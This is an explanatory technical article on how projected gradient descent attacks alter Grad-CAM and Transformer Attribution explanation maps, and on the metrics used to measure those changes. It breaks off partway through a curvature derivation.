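# How PGD attacks change Grad-CAM and transformer relevance maps

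## Grad-CAM, transformer relevance maps and the PGD attack

An explanation map, also called a saliency map or an attribution map, is an array of scores, one per pixel or patch, intended to show how much each part of an image mattered to a model's output. People usually lay it over the image in colour, as a heat map. Two methods of making these maps recur in work on image classifiers. Grad-CAM, which dates from 2016, suits convolutional networks. Transformer Attribution (TA), which Chefer, Gur and Wolf introduced in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020), suits the newer transformer models. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a standard attack on classifiers. It alters an image by amounts that a person would hardly notice until the classifier gives a wrong answer, and the alteration can also change the explanation map.

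In the original Grad-CAM paper, *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) altered a photograph of a boxer dog and a cat so that VGG-16, a convolutional network, labelled it "airliner" with a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer" fell from 0.40 to about $10^{-20}$. Grad-CAM maps of the altered image for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still highlighted the dog and the cat, and the researchers took this as a sign that Grad-CAM is robust to adversarial noise.

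If the heat map of such an image is meant to show where the network finds evidence for a dog, it should highlight the dog, and it does. But a user who sees only the label "airliner" would want the "airliner" map, which the figure doesn't include. A fixed-class comparison uses the clean and attacked maps for the same class, usually the true one. A predicted-class comparison sets the clean map for "boxer" beside the attacked map for "airliner", and these could differ a great deal even if the method worked perfectly, because they explain different classes. The example is also a single picture, so it doesn't show how often the maps stay correct under attack.

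### The parts of a classifier that the maps use

A classifier takes an image and computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class on a fixed list. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The gradient of a logit with respect to a number inside the network is the rate at which the logit changes as that number increases slightly. In a convolutional network, small learned filters slide over the image, and each produces a feature map (or channel), a grid of numbers that measure how strongly the filter responds at each place.

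A vision transformer instead cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, called a patch token. It adds a class token, which belongs to no patch, and computes its prediction from that token's final state. The tokens pass through a stack of blocks, which use attention to move information between tokens. Each block has several attention heads. Each head computes a table of weights in which row $i$ gives the share that token $i$ takes from every token, so each row sums to one. ViT-B/16, a common model, divides an image of 224 by 224 pixels into a 14 by 14 grid of patches, which gives 196 patch tokens and one class token. It has 12 blocks of 12 heads each.

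### Grad-CAM step by step

Grad-CAM starts from a chosen class $c$ and a chosen convolutional layer, normally the last. The feature maps there still have a spatial layout, but they respond to larger structures such as parts of objects. Let $y^c$ be the logit of the class and $A^k_{ij}$ the value of the $k$-th feature map at row $i$ and column $j$. A backward pass through the later layers gives the gradient of $y^c$ with respect to each of these values. Averaging the gradients over the $Z$ positions of a feature map gives that feature map one weight:

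$$g^k_{ij} = \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad \alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} g^k_{ij}$$

The explanation map is the weighted sum of the feature maps, after a function called ReLU has replaced every negative total with zero:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Suppose a layer has only two feature maps. The first has a weight of 0.5 and the value 4 in its top left corner, and the second has a weight of −0.2 and the value 3 in its bottom right corner. All other values are zero. The weighted sum is 2 at the top left and −0.6 at the bottom right. ReLU sets the negative value to zero, so the map highlights only the top left corner. Selvaraju and colleagues included ReLU because they wanted the map to show only regions that count as evidence for the class. They found that without ReLU, the maps sometimes spread beyond the object and located it less accurately.

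In VGG-16, Grad-CAM produces a 14 by 14 grid of numbers, which software interpolates to the size of the image. The software then usually rescales the values to run from 0 to 1, which discards their absolute size. Grad-CAM also works from the logit rather than the probability. A map for "boxer" can therefore look as vivid when the probability of "boxer" is $10^{-20}$ as when it is 0.40.

### Grad-CAM on a vision transformer

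The formula above needs feature maps, which a vision transformer doesn't have in the same sense. Its tokens form a list, and arranging them in a grid requires knowing which patch each token came from. Applying Grad-CAM to a vision transformer therefore requires choosing a replacement for $A^k$. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the options.

To apply Grad-CAM to a vision transformer, the user first chooses a block and what to read from it, which can be the tokens entering the block, the attention weights, the output of each head, or one of three quantities from the block's second half. The weights can come from gradients averaged over the patch tokens or from the gradient at the class token alone. If there are several heads, the user can sum them before or after ReLU. Finally, the user drops the class token and reshapes the remaining 196 scores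 into a 14 by 14 grid. For a single ViT-B/16 model, Wall and colleagues count well over 100 plausible maps of the same image and class. In their examples, some maps cover the object, some cover the background, and some look almost like the negative of others.

Grad-CAM doesn't work on the output of a transformer's last layer, because only the class token goes on to the final classification and the gradient at every patch token is therefore zero. Chefer and colleagues faced this problem when they needed Grad-CAM as a baseline. They used the attention weights of the last block instead, taking the class token's row from each head and treating the heads as channels. They called this the best way they had found, and Wall and colleagues class it as a heuristic. The widely used library pytorch-grad-cam uses the normalised tokens at the entrance to a block.

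Papers seldom report which version they used. Wall and colleagues screened about 550 candidate papers published since 2021 and found 175 that applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to a vision transformer. Of these, 101 (58%) cited only the original method or others designed for convolutional networks. Only 26 (15%) justified the adaptation or built on a paper that had done so. Those 26 used 13 different adaptations. Another 18 cited a suitable paper without stating that they had followed it, 17 cited only the software library, and 13 cited nothing. The audit covers the main computer vision conferences, NeurIPS and the journal *IEEE Access*, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere.

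This habit is a problem for research on attacks, because the same attack could badly disturb one of the hundred maps and hardly change another. Saying that PGD moved "the Grad-CAM map" of a transformer by some amount means little without specifying the block, tokens and weighting.

### Attention rollout and relevance propagation

Other methods start from the transformer's own structure. In their review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) note that designers of these methods must decide what to base the explanation on, for instance attention weights or propagated relevance. TA uses both, so it helps to understand each one first.

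Attention rollout follows attention alone. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, average the heads of each block into one matrix $W$ and mix it in equal parts with the identity matrix $I$, which stands for the skip connection, the path that carries every token past the attention step unchanged. They then multiply the resulting matrices across the blocks:

$$A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I, \qquad \text{rollout} = A_{\text{last}} \cdots A_2 A_1$$

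Each entry of the product adds up all the routes by which information could have travelled from an input token to a final one. In a small text model, Abnar and Zuidema found that rollout scores for the last layer had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the effect of blanking out each word, compared with 0.29 for the last layer's raw attention. They also warned that the method rests on many simplifying assumptions. The formula does not include a class, so an image's rollout map is the same for "boxer" as for "airliner", and fixed-class and predicted-class comparisons give the same result.

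Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues presented in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015), does begin with a class. It passes the class score backwards through the network, and each neuron divides the relevance it receives among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. In the version for positive contributions, let $z_{ji}$ be the value of input $j$ times the weight that connects it to neuron $i$, with a negative value or weight counted as zero. Input $j$ then receives

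$$R_j = \sum_i \frac{z_{ji}}{\sum_k z_{ki}}\, R_i$$

where $k$ runs over all the inputs of neuron $i$. An input that supplied three quarters of a neuron's activation thus gets three quarters of its relevance, and the total stays the same from layer to layer. This property is known as conservation.

Transformers cause two difficulties here. First, a skip connection adds two numbers that may have opposite signs. If 1000 and −999 add up to 1, splitting one unit of relevance proportionally gives 1000 to one branch and −999 to the other, and these shares are useless even though their total is correct. Second, attention multiplies two computed matrices, and if each receives relevance by the usual rule, the total doubles. Chefer and colleagues address both problems by rescaling the two shares according to their absolute size, which in the skip-connection example gives each branch about one half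 and restores the total.

AttnLRP (Achtibat et al., 2024) adapts LRP to the attention layers of transformers. A later variant of LRP, *HiLRP* (2026), handles the doubling by splitting relevance equally between two computed quantities when the network multiplies them. For softmax, it treats the denominator as a fixed number. These few rules cover many kinds of attention because HiLRP reduces each kind to four types of operation, including linear maps, products of two computed quantities, and normalisations.

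### Transformer Attribution step by step

Like rollout, TA multiplies across blocks, but it replaces the plain attention weights with values that depend on the class. For a class $t$, it works as follows.

1. Start at the output with a relevance of one for class $t$ and zero for every other class, and pass it back through the layers by LRP, with the rescaling just described. Each attention matrix $A^{(b)}$, where $b$ numbers the blocks, then has a relevance score for every entry. Write these scores as $R^{(b)}$.
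2. Compute the gradient of the class score with respect to every entry of the same matrix, $\nabla A^{(b)}$.
3. Multiply the two tables entry by entry, set the negative products to zero, and average over the heads.
4. Add the identity matrix for the skip connection:

$$\bar{A}^{(b)} = I + \mathbb{E}_h\big[(\nabla A^{(b)} \odot R^{(b)})^+\big]$$

5. Multiply across all $B$ blocks, with block 1 the nearest to the output:

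$$C = \bar{A}^{(1)} \bar{A}^{(2)} \cdots \bar{A}^{(B)}$$

6. Take the class token's row of $C$, drop the entry for the class token itself, fold the remaining 196 numbers into a 14 by 14 grid, and stretch the grid to the size of the image.

In step 4, $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication and $\mathbb{E}_h$ means the average over heads. Step 3 keeps an entry only if its relevance and its gradient have the same sign. Each number in the grid covers 16 by 16 pixels, as with Grad-CAM on VGG-16, so the stretched map looks smoother than the values it is made from.

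Chefer and colleagues compared the maps with the outlines of objects in 4,276 images. The maps and outlines agreed on 79.7% of pixels for the full TA method, 73.5% for rollout, and 64.4% for their transformer version of Grad-CAM. TA restricted to the block nearest the output still reached 78.3%, while a block close to the input gave only 60.3%, so most of the shape of a TA map comes from the end of the network. Replacing the gradients with attention weights lowered the full method's agreement to 77.7%. Agreement with outlines shows that a map finds the object, but a model can rely on something other than the object.

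The same three researchers soon published a simpler version, and the two are easy to confuse. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, wanted a method that would also cover models combining images with text. They dropped LRP and put the attention weights themselves in its place:

$$\bar{A} = \mathbb{E}_h\big[(\nabla A \odot A)^+\big], \qquad C \leftarrow C + \bar{A}\,C$$

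Here $C$ starts as the identity matrix, and the update runs through the blocks from input to output. Since $C + \bar{A}C$ equals $(I + \bar{A})C$, the result for an ordinary vision transformer is the same chain of products as in TA, except that $A$ replaces $R$. The generic version is easier to implement because it needs only one set of gradients and no special backward rules. The two could behave differently under attack, because relevance depends on every layer between the attention matrix and the output, while an attention weight depends only on what comes before it. A study that refers only to "Chefer's method" could have tested either version.

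### Projected gradient descent

The maps use gradients with respect to quantities inside the network. PGD uses the gradient with respect to the image. It needs a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that grows as a model with parameters $\theta$ gives the correct label $y$ of image $x$ a lower probability. It also needs a perturbation budget $\epsilon$, the largest permitted change to any single colour value. The images within the budget form what mathematicians call an $\ell_\infty$ ball around the original, since the $\ell_\infty$ distance between two images is their largest difference at any one value. Within this ball the attack looks for an image with a high loss, by repeating

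$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

The sign function discards the magnitude of each gradient component, so every colour value with a nonzero gradient moves up or down by the full step $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi$ then moves any value outside the permitted range to the nearest value within it.

If a pixel's red value is 120 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, a budget of 8/255 keeps it between 112 and 128. The budget is written as a fraction because many programs store colours as numbers from 0 to 1. With a step of 2/255, the first step takes the value to 122 or 118. If the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the value reaches 128 after four steps. A fifth step would take it to 130, but the projection returns it to 128. Ten steps could cover a distance of 20, which is more than the budget allows, but the extra steps give the value time to turn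 round if its best direction reverses as other pixels change. A red value of 3 could move only between 0 and 11, since colours cannot be negative. Green and blue move independently of red, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 such values. The attack can change all of them at once, each by at most about 3% of the scale.

The usual citation for the attack is *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), who credit the repeated-step form to earlier work by Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio. They added a random starting point inside the ball and argued that PGD is about as strong as any attack that relies on gradients alone. For CIFAR10, a set of small images in ten classes, they used a budget of 8 and steps of 2 on the 0 to 255 scale. A network they had trained to resist the attack classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, 50.0%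 after 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% after 20. Because accuracy depends on the number of steps, any report of an attack should give that number along with the budget.

When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from many random points around the same image, the runs ended with very similar losses but quite different perturbations, nearly at right angles to one another. Two runs can therefore fool a classifier equally well by changing the pixels in unrelated ways. Those changes may not have the same effect on the explanation map, so a result from one run per image may partly reflect the starting point.

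### What an attack can aim at

The PGD formula increases the loss on the true label, without specifying which wrong label the model should predict. An attacker who wants a particular label, such as "airliner", can instead decrease the loss for that label. Grad-CAM is differentiable, so an attacker can also target the explanation map by adding a term to the loss for the distance between the current map and a desired one, then running the same loop of steps and projections.

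*On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training* (Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks by their intended effect on the label and on the map. The scheme comes from *SoK*, an earlier survey by Noppel and Wressnegger.

| Attack | Label | Explanation map | What a person checking the result sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-only | changed | ignored | a wrong label, with whatever map happens to result |
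| Explanation-preserving | changed | kept | a wrong label with the original map |
| Prediction-preserving | kept | changed | the original label with a misleading map |
| Dual | changed | changed | a wrong label with a map that the attacker has altered on purpose |

Hahnemann and colleagues also list an explanation-only attack, which changes the map without regard to the label. An attack that changes the map can push it either as far as possible from the original or towards a chosen picture, which in their case is a plain square.

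Ordinary PGD targets only the prediction. "Ignored" in the table means that the attacker tries neither to change the map nor to preserve it, so the map may change a lot or not at all. The Grad-CAM maps for the boxer and the cat persisted under this kind of attack, but that result doesn't show how Grad-CAM would have performed if the attacker had included the maps in the loss.

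## How a change in a map is measured

Write $M(x,c)$ for the explanation map of image $x$ and class $c$. A successful attack turns $x$ into $x'$ and moves the model's prediction from $c$ to $c'$. A user who always asks for the map of the predicted class gets $M(x,c)$ before the attack and $M(x',c')$ after it. The difference between these two maps has two parts:

$$M(x',c') - M(x,c) = [M(x',c) - M(x,c)] + [M(x',c') - M(x',c)]$$

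The first bracket is the change for a fixed class. Selvaraju and colleagues looked at this part when they drew the "boxer" map of an image that VGG-16 labelled "airliner". The second bracket is the change from switching class on the attacked image. A fixed-class comparison measures only the first bracket, and a predicted-class comparison measures the sum. (One could also switch class on the clean image and attack it afterwards. The sum would be the same, but the two parts would usually have different sizes.)

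Suppose an image has only four patches, with a dog in the first two and background in the other two. The clean "boxer" map is (0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05). After an attack the model predicts "airliner", and the "airliner" map is (0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40). The change between the predicted-class maps is therefore (−0.40, −0.10, 0.15, 0.35). If the "boxer" map of the attacked image is (0.45, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10), the fixed-class change is only (−0.05, 0, 0, 0.05), and the remaining (−0.35, −0.10, 0.15, 0.30) comes from the class switch. The predicted-class comparison thus greatly overstates how much the attack changed the "boxer" map.

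The second bracket also affects comparisons between methods. It is always zero for attention rollout, which ignores the class. Chefer and colleagues found that several versions of LRP also produce roughly the same map for every class. In a predicted-class comparison, these methods therefore have an advantage over Grad-CAM and TA that is unrelated to resisting attacks.

### Why a faithful map should change with the prediction

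Faithfulness means that a map reflects what the model's output depends on. If an attack makes a network's "airliner" score depend on the background, a faithful "airliner" map should highlight the background. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues argued more generally in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (2022) that an explanation should differ between two inputs whenever the model behaves differently on them, even if the label is the same. In a small network they trained, some slightly altered inputs kept their label while their internal representations came to resemble those of the other class.

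For some maps, a change is a mathematical necessity. Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, considered maps whose values add up to the logit of the class, a property called completeness. If the "boxer" logit falls by some amount, the values of the "boxer" map must change by at least that amount in total, and a rise in the "airliner" logit has the same effect on the "airliner" map. For the label to flip, "airliner" must make up the whole of the lead that "boxer" had on the clean image. Boopathy and colleagues add up the absolute changes in each map and take the average $D$ of the two totals, which gives

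$$D \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\big(f_y(x) - f_{y'}(x)\big)$$

where $f_y$ and $f_{y'}$ are the logits of the true and the wrong class. If those logits were 10 and 4 on the clean image, $D$ is at least 3 for every successful attack, however the attacker chose the pixels.

The bound covers the two classes together. An attack could leave the "boxer" logit at 10 and raise "airliner" above it, and the "boxer" map need not change. Comparing only the true-class maps can therefore miss the attack's effect. When Boopathy and colleagues built attacks to preserve only the true-class map, the wrong-class map differed from its clean version even more than after ordinary PGD.

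Their proof applies to class activation mapping, the predecessor of Grad-CAM, in networks that average each feature map just before the final classification. It doesn't directly apply to Grad-CAM maps as people usually draw them, because ReLU removes negative values and rescaling discards the total. TA also removes negative products, so its values may not add up to the logit either.

### Comparing one map with another

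The simplest measure is mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between corresponding patches. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two maps, treated as vectors, so it depends on the proportions within each map and not on overall strength. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) similarly distinguishes Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences, which captures absolute drift, from cosine distance, which emphasises relative importance.

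Rank correlation uses only the order of the patches. Spearman's version replaces each score with its rank and runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. Top-$k$ overlap is the share of the $k$ highest-scoring patches that both maps have in common. Structural similarity (SSIM), which comes from research on image quality, compares the average, the spread and the pattern of values within small windows:

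$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + c_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + c_2)}{(\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + c_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + c_2)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of a window, $\sigma^2$ its variance and $\sigma_{ab}$ the covariance of the two windows. The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero.

The table shows these measures for the clean and attacked predicted-class maps from the four-patch example. The last column compares two almost uniform maps, (0.265, 0.255, 0.245, 0.235) and the same numbers in reverse order. SSIM treats each map as one window and uses the usual constants.

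| Measure | Identical maps | Four-patch example | Almost uniform maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0 | 0.079 | 0.0005 |
| Cosine similarity | 1 | 0.53 | 0.996 |
| Spearman's rank correlation | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Top-2 overlap | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| SSIM | 1 | −0.87 | 0.57 |

In the four-patch example, the order of importance is completely reversed, yet the cosine is 0.53, which looks like moderate agreement. The cosine of two maps without negative values can't fall below zero, and 0.53 is the lowest that any ordering of the attacked values could give here, because the largest clean value is paired with the smallest attacked one, and so on down the list. Shuffling the attacked values at random would give about 0.76 on average. Subtracting each map's mean before computing the cosine gives the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which is −0.99 in this example.

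Rank correlation and top-$k$ overlap have the opposite weakness. They give the almost uniform maps the worst possible scores, although no patch changed by more than 0.03. In a real map, many values are often close to zero, and tiny changes in them can reorder thousands of pixels.

Rescaling can remove the difference between the four-patch example and the almost uniform maps. If software stretches every map to run from 0 to 1, the mean squared error rises to 0.56 for both. Rescaling also hides a loss of strength, because after stretching, an attacked map of (0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04) looks the same as one with values ten times as large. The numbers in a study are hard to interpret unless it specifies the rescaling.

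Measures with the same name can have different scales. Kendall's rank correlation is based on whether two maps rank each pair of pixels in the same order. It usually runs from −1 to 1, with values near 0 for unrelated maps. *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) defines it as the proportion of pairs in the same order, which runs from 0 to 1 and would be about 0.5 for unrelated maps. A Kendall score of 0 could therefore mean either no relation or a complete reversal, depending on the definition.

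A low rank correlation doesn't necessarily indicate an attack. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six explanation methods on four tasks. The median Spearman correlation between different methods' explanations of the same predictions on the same inputs was below 0.5.

### Small shifts and thresholds

Top-$k$ overlap requires an exact match, so a highlighted spot that moves by one pixel counts as lost. Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023) found in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* that this could make random noise look as damaging as a purpose-built attack. They used Integrated Gradients, which averages pixel gradients along a path from a baseline picture, such as a black one, to the actual image. After an attack on one flower photograph, only 14% of the top 1,000 pixels were still in the top 1,000.

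Kamath and colleagues then counted a pixel as matched if it lay close to a top pixel in the other map. A one-pixel margin raised the overlap to 25% or 37%, depending on which map received the margin, and a two-pixel margin raised it to 40% or 62%. On two sets of small greyscale images, plain overlap was about 40%, while their measure with a one-pixel margin gave over 90%.

A margin of one or two pixels would make less difference for Grad-CAM and TA. On ViT-B/16, each score covers 16 by 16 pixels, so the top 1,000 pixels of a stretched map amount to about four patches. The map's 50,176 pixel values are interpolated from 196 scores, so they are not independent. Computing the overlap on the original 14 by 14 grid avoids this false precision.

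Intersection over union (IoU) is another common measure of overlap. It is the number of pixels highlighted in both maps divided by the number highlighted in at least one, where a pixel counts as highlighted if its value is above a threshold. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026) used IoU to compare chest X-ray maps from three convolutional networks before and after further training. The study involved no attack and kept only the 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly both times. With LayerCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, InceptionV3 had more stable maps than DenseNet201 (0.777 against 0.699). With Grad-CAM++, another relative, DenseNet201 had the more stable maps (0.690 against 0.643).

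In their results, the ranking of the models also depends on the measure. For the LayerCAM maps, InceptionV3 had the highest IoU and ResNet50V2 the lowest (0.519). ResNet50V2 had the highest correlation between the maps' values (0.403) and InceptionV3 the lowest (0.220). The two measures can disagree because a map can highlight much the same region as before while the pattern inside that region changes.

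### Comparing a map with the outline of an object

A second group of measures compares each map with a hand-drawn outline of the object. The attack changes colours only slightly and doesn't move the dog, so the same outline works for both the clean and the attacked image. Chefer and colleagues use three such scores. The replication study *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (2025) computes them on images altered by PGD.

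Pixel accuracy and mean IoU both count a pixel as part of the object if its score exceeds the map's mean. Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels on which the map and the outline agree, while mean IoU averages the IoU for the object and for the background. In the four-patch example, the mean is 0.25 for both maps. The clean map selects the two dog patches and gets a perfect score on both measures, while the attacked "airliner" map selects the two background patches and gets zero on both. The "boxer" map of the attacked image still gets perfect scores. Stretching a map to run from 0 to 1 doesn't change these scores, because the threshold moves with the values.

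Average precision doesn't require a threshold. We rank the patches from highest score to lowest, and at each patch that belongs to the object, we compute the share of patches so far that belong to the object. Average precision is the mean of these shares. In the attacked map, the dog patches rank third and fourth, so the shares are 1/3 and 2/4, and their mean is about 0.42. A completely wrong order can therefore still get a fair score if the object fills half the image. Pixel accuracy has a similar baseline, since an empty map labels about 70% of the pixels correctly if the object covers 30% of the image.

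These scores also depend on which class the map explains. If a photograph shows a dog and no airliner, scoring an "airliner" map against the dog's outline penalises the map for not highlighting an object it wasn't meant to explain.

### Comparing a map with the model

A third family of measures hides parts of the image and records how the model's predictions change. Positive masking hides the most relevant pixels first, and negative masking hides the least relevant first. The replication study masks 10% to 90% of the pixels in 10-point steps, measures the share of correct predictions at each step, and computes the area under the resulting curve. With a good map, accuracy falls quickly under positive masking and slowly under negative masking. Researchers can use the map for either the predicted class or the true class.

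An attack makes these curves harder to interpret. If PGD has already reduced accuracy from 90% to 5%, positive masking may produce a very small area under the curve. That would normally indicate an excellent map, but here the attack caused nearly all of the drop in accuracy. Masking can also remove part of the perturbation and restore the correct prediction. A fair test needs the accuracy before masking for each condition, and it must specify whether the masks are applied to the clean or the attacked image.

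Removing the features an explanation selects and keeping only those features test different things. If a dog's head and its body are each enough for the label, hiding the head changes the model's output little, yet the model still correctly labels an image showing only the head. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines one measure of each kind and a third called infidelity, and shows that any two of the three can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order.

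Infidelity comes from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*. It treats the map $\Phi$ as a set of predictions about the model $f$. If one subtracts some amount $I$ from the image, the map implies that the score will fall by $I^{\top}\Phi$, the sum over all pixels of the amount removed times the map's value there. Infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction:

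$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_I\big[(I^{\top}\Phi - (f(x) - f(x-I)))^2\big]$$

A lower score is better. The score depends on the kind of change $I$, such as noise or the removal of square blocks, and on the scale of the map. A heat map stretched to run from 0 to 1 can no longer be used to predict the size of the fall.

### When the scores barely move

In a 2024 experiment, researchers attacked an image classifier and examined explanations from three methods: Grad-CAM; SmoothGrad, which averages pixel gradients over many noisy copies of an image; and LIME, which hides parts of the image and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a one-step attack, reduced accuracy from 89.94% to 58.73%. The basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats smaller steps much like PGD without the random start, reduced it to 45.50%. The scores for overlap and error between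 maps barely changed.

A small measured change in the maps is weak evidence that the explanations are robust. If the prediction changes but the map of the predicted class seems not to, the map may be failing to reflect the new prediction, or the measures may be too coarse to register a change in the map. Two maps that each highlight a different 5% of an image at full strength, and nothing else, have no highlighted area in common, yet their mean squared error is only 0.10 on a scale that goes up to 1. Averaging over all the images dilutes the effect further, because FGSM left more than half of them correctly classified.

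Such a result would be easier to interpret if the study reported images whose label changed separately from those whose label did not, and also computed the same score for pairs of maps from unrelated images. If those pairs score almost as well as a clean map and its attacked version, the score can't show that the maps are stable. A fooling rate, the share of images whose score passes some threshold of change, needs this baseline too.

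### Separating the method from the model

A change in a map may come from the explanation method or from the network it explains. Standard stability tests measure the largest change in the map within a small neighbourhood of the image, which Yeh and colleagues call max-sensitivity. Agarwal and colleagues point out that such tests tend to assume that the model treats nearby images alike. They proposed dividing the relative change in the map by the change in the input, the network's internal representation, or the logits. The ratio that uses the logits is called relative output stability, and a high value means that the map changed a lot while the logits changed little.

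The ratio can get worse even when SSIM improves. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) used plain pixel gradients and Integrated Gradients to compare ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, which are trained on attacked images with their correct labels. After adversarial training, the maps of noisy and clean images were more alike by SSIM, but relative output stability got worse. For pixel gradients on CIFAR10, it rose from 2.33 to 2.55, where lower is better. Both can happen because adversarial training also makes the logits less sensitive. If the change in a map halves while the change in the logits falls to a quarter, the ratio doubles.

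Agarwal and colleagues compute all three ratios only for altered inputs that keep their label. This rule would exclude every image on which a PGD attack succeeded.

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, argue that the usual tests blame the explanation method for changes in the network itself. They call two images similar only if they are close to each other and the network also gives them nearly the same logit for the predicted class:

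$$|F_y(x) - F_y(\tilde{x})| \le \delta, \qquad \|\tilde{x} - x\|_2 \le \rho$$

Output similarity-based robustness (OSR) is the average Euclidean distance between the map of $x$ and the maps of images that count as similar to it. A lower OSR means a more robust explanation method. The boxer image that VGG-16 labelled "airliner" would not count as similar to the original, because its "boxer" logit fell sharply.

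Random noise is a poor source of similar images because it often changes the label. When Kiourti and colleagues added uniform noise of up to 0.05 to an image, about half of the noisy copies received the wrong label, and at 0.06, 85% did. They therefore trained a generative adversarial network for each image, in which one network produces pictures and another tries to distinguish them from about 1,500 copies of the original. One extra loss term steers the logit towards a gap of $\delta$, and another keeps the label the same.

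The test of OSR used a good and a bad network trained on each of three datasets. Their accuracies were 83.9% and 56.9% on CIFAR10, and 94.5% and 76.5% on chest X-rays. An older sensitivity measure ranked the explanation methods differently for the good and the bad networks. On CIFAR10, for example, it ranked Integrated Gradients last for the good network and fourth for the bad one. OSR ranked the methods in the same order for both. This supports the claim that OSR depends less on network quality, although a consistent ranking isn't necessarily correct.

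Some of the network's own changes could still affect OSR. Kiourti and colleagues' examples use a $\delta$ of 5, which is a wide gap for a logit. The network can also reach the same logit for two images in different ways. The methods they tested include LRP and several based on pixel gradients, but not Grad-CAM or TA.

### The limits of stability

A method that returns the same bright spot in the middle of the picture for every image and class has an OSR of zero and a rank correlation and cosine similarity of 1, because no attack can change its map. It might even match object outlines reasonably well, since photographers tend to put their subject in the centre. Yeh and colleagues raise this objection to their own measure, max-sensitivity, which is lowest for a constant explanation even though such an explanation contains no information about the model. They add that a map may reasonably be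 sensitive if the model is.

Yeh and colleagues therefore looked at sensitivity and infidelity together. Applying SmoothGrad to pixel gradients on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, lowered max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84, so the maps became both steadier and more faithful. Kiourti and colleagues, however, found that SmoothGrad was the second most robust method they compared but the least faithful. The two studies define fidelity differently. Yeh and colleagues use the squared error described above, while Kiourti and colleagues use the correlation between the summed scores of groups of pixels and the fall in the logit when those pixels are removed. Yeh and colleagues also compared SmoothGrad with the unsmoothed version of the same map, whereas Kiourti and colleagues ranked it against other methods.

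## Mathematical analysis of why the maps move

The simplest explanation map is the gradient of a class's logit with respect to every colour value in the image. A large entry means the logit is sensitive to that value. Grad-CAM and TA use gradients with respect to quantities inside the network, but the plain gradient map shows most clearly how a small change to an image can cause a large change in its explanation.

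### Curvature and the gradient map

Let $y(x)$ be the logit of the class that the map explains and $d$ the change to the image. To a first approximation, the map changes by

$$\nabla y(x+d) - \nabla y(x) \approx H d$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $y$. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which the $i$-th component of the gradient changes as colour value $j$ increases.

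*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) starts from this approximation and points out that a linear model has no second derivatives. Its gradient map is its list of weights, which is the same for every image. PGD can still change the label of a linear classifier, because many tiny changes add up, but the map for a fixed class does not change.

When the logit is a curved function of the image, the map for a fixed class can change too. For example, suppose an image has two values and the logit is $y = x_1 + 5x_2^2$, with the gradient $(1, 10x_2)$ as the map. At the point (1, 0) the map is (1, 0), so only the first value appears to matter. Raising the second value to 0.2 changes the map to (1, 2), although the logit rises only from 1 to 1.2.

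For a change $d$ of fixed Euclidean length, the map moves furthest when $d$ points along the eigenvector of $H$ whose eigenvalue is largest in absolute value. The distance it moves is then that absolute value times the length of $d$. This length can be large even when the PGD budget looks small. A change of 8/255 in each of an image's 150,528 colour values has a Euclidean length of about 12, and the second derivatives at the starting point may not predict the map's movement well over that distance.

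Ghorbani and colleagues use a very simple model to show why the number of inputs matters. Let $y = g(w^{\top}x)$, where $w$ is a list of weights and $g$ is a smooth curve. The relative change in every entry of the gradient map is then approximately

$$\frac{(w^{\top}d)\, g''(w^{\top}x)}{g'(w^{\top}x)}$$

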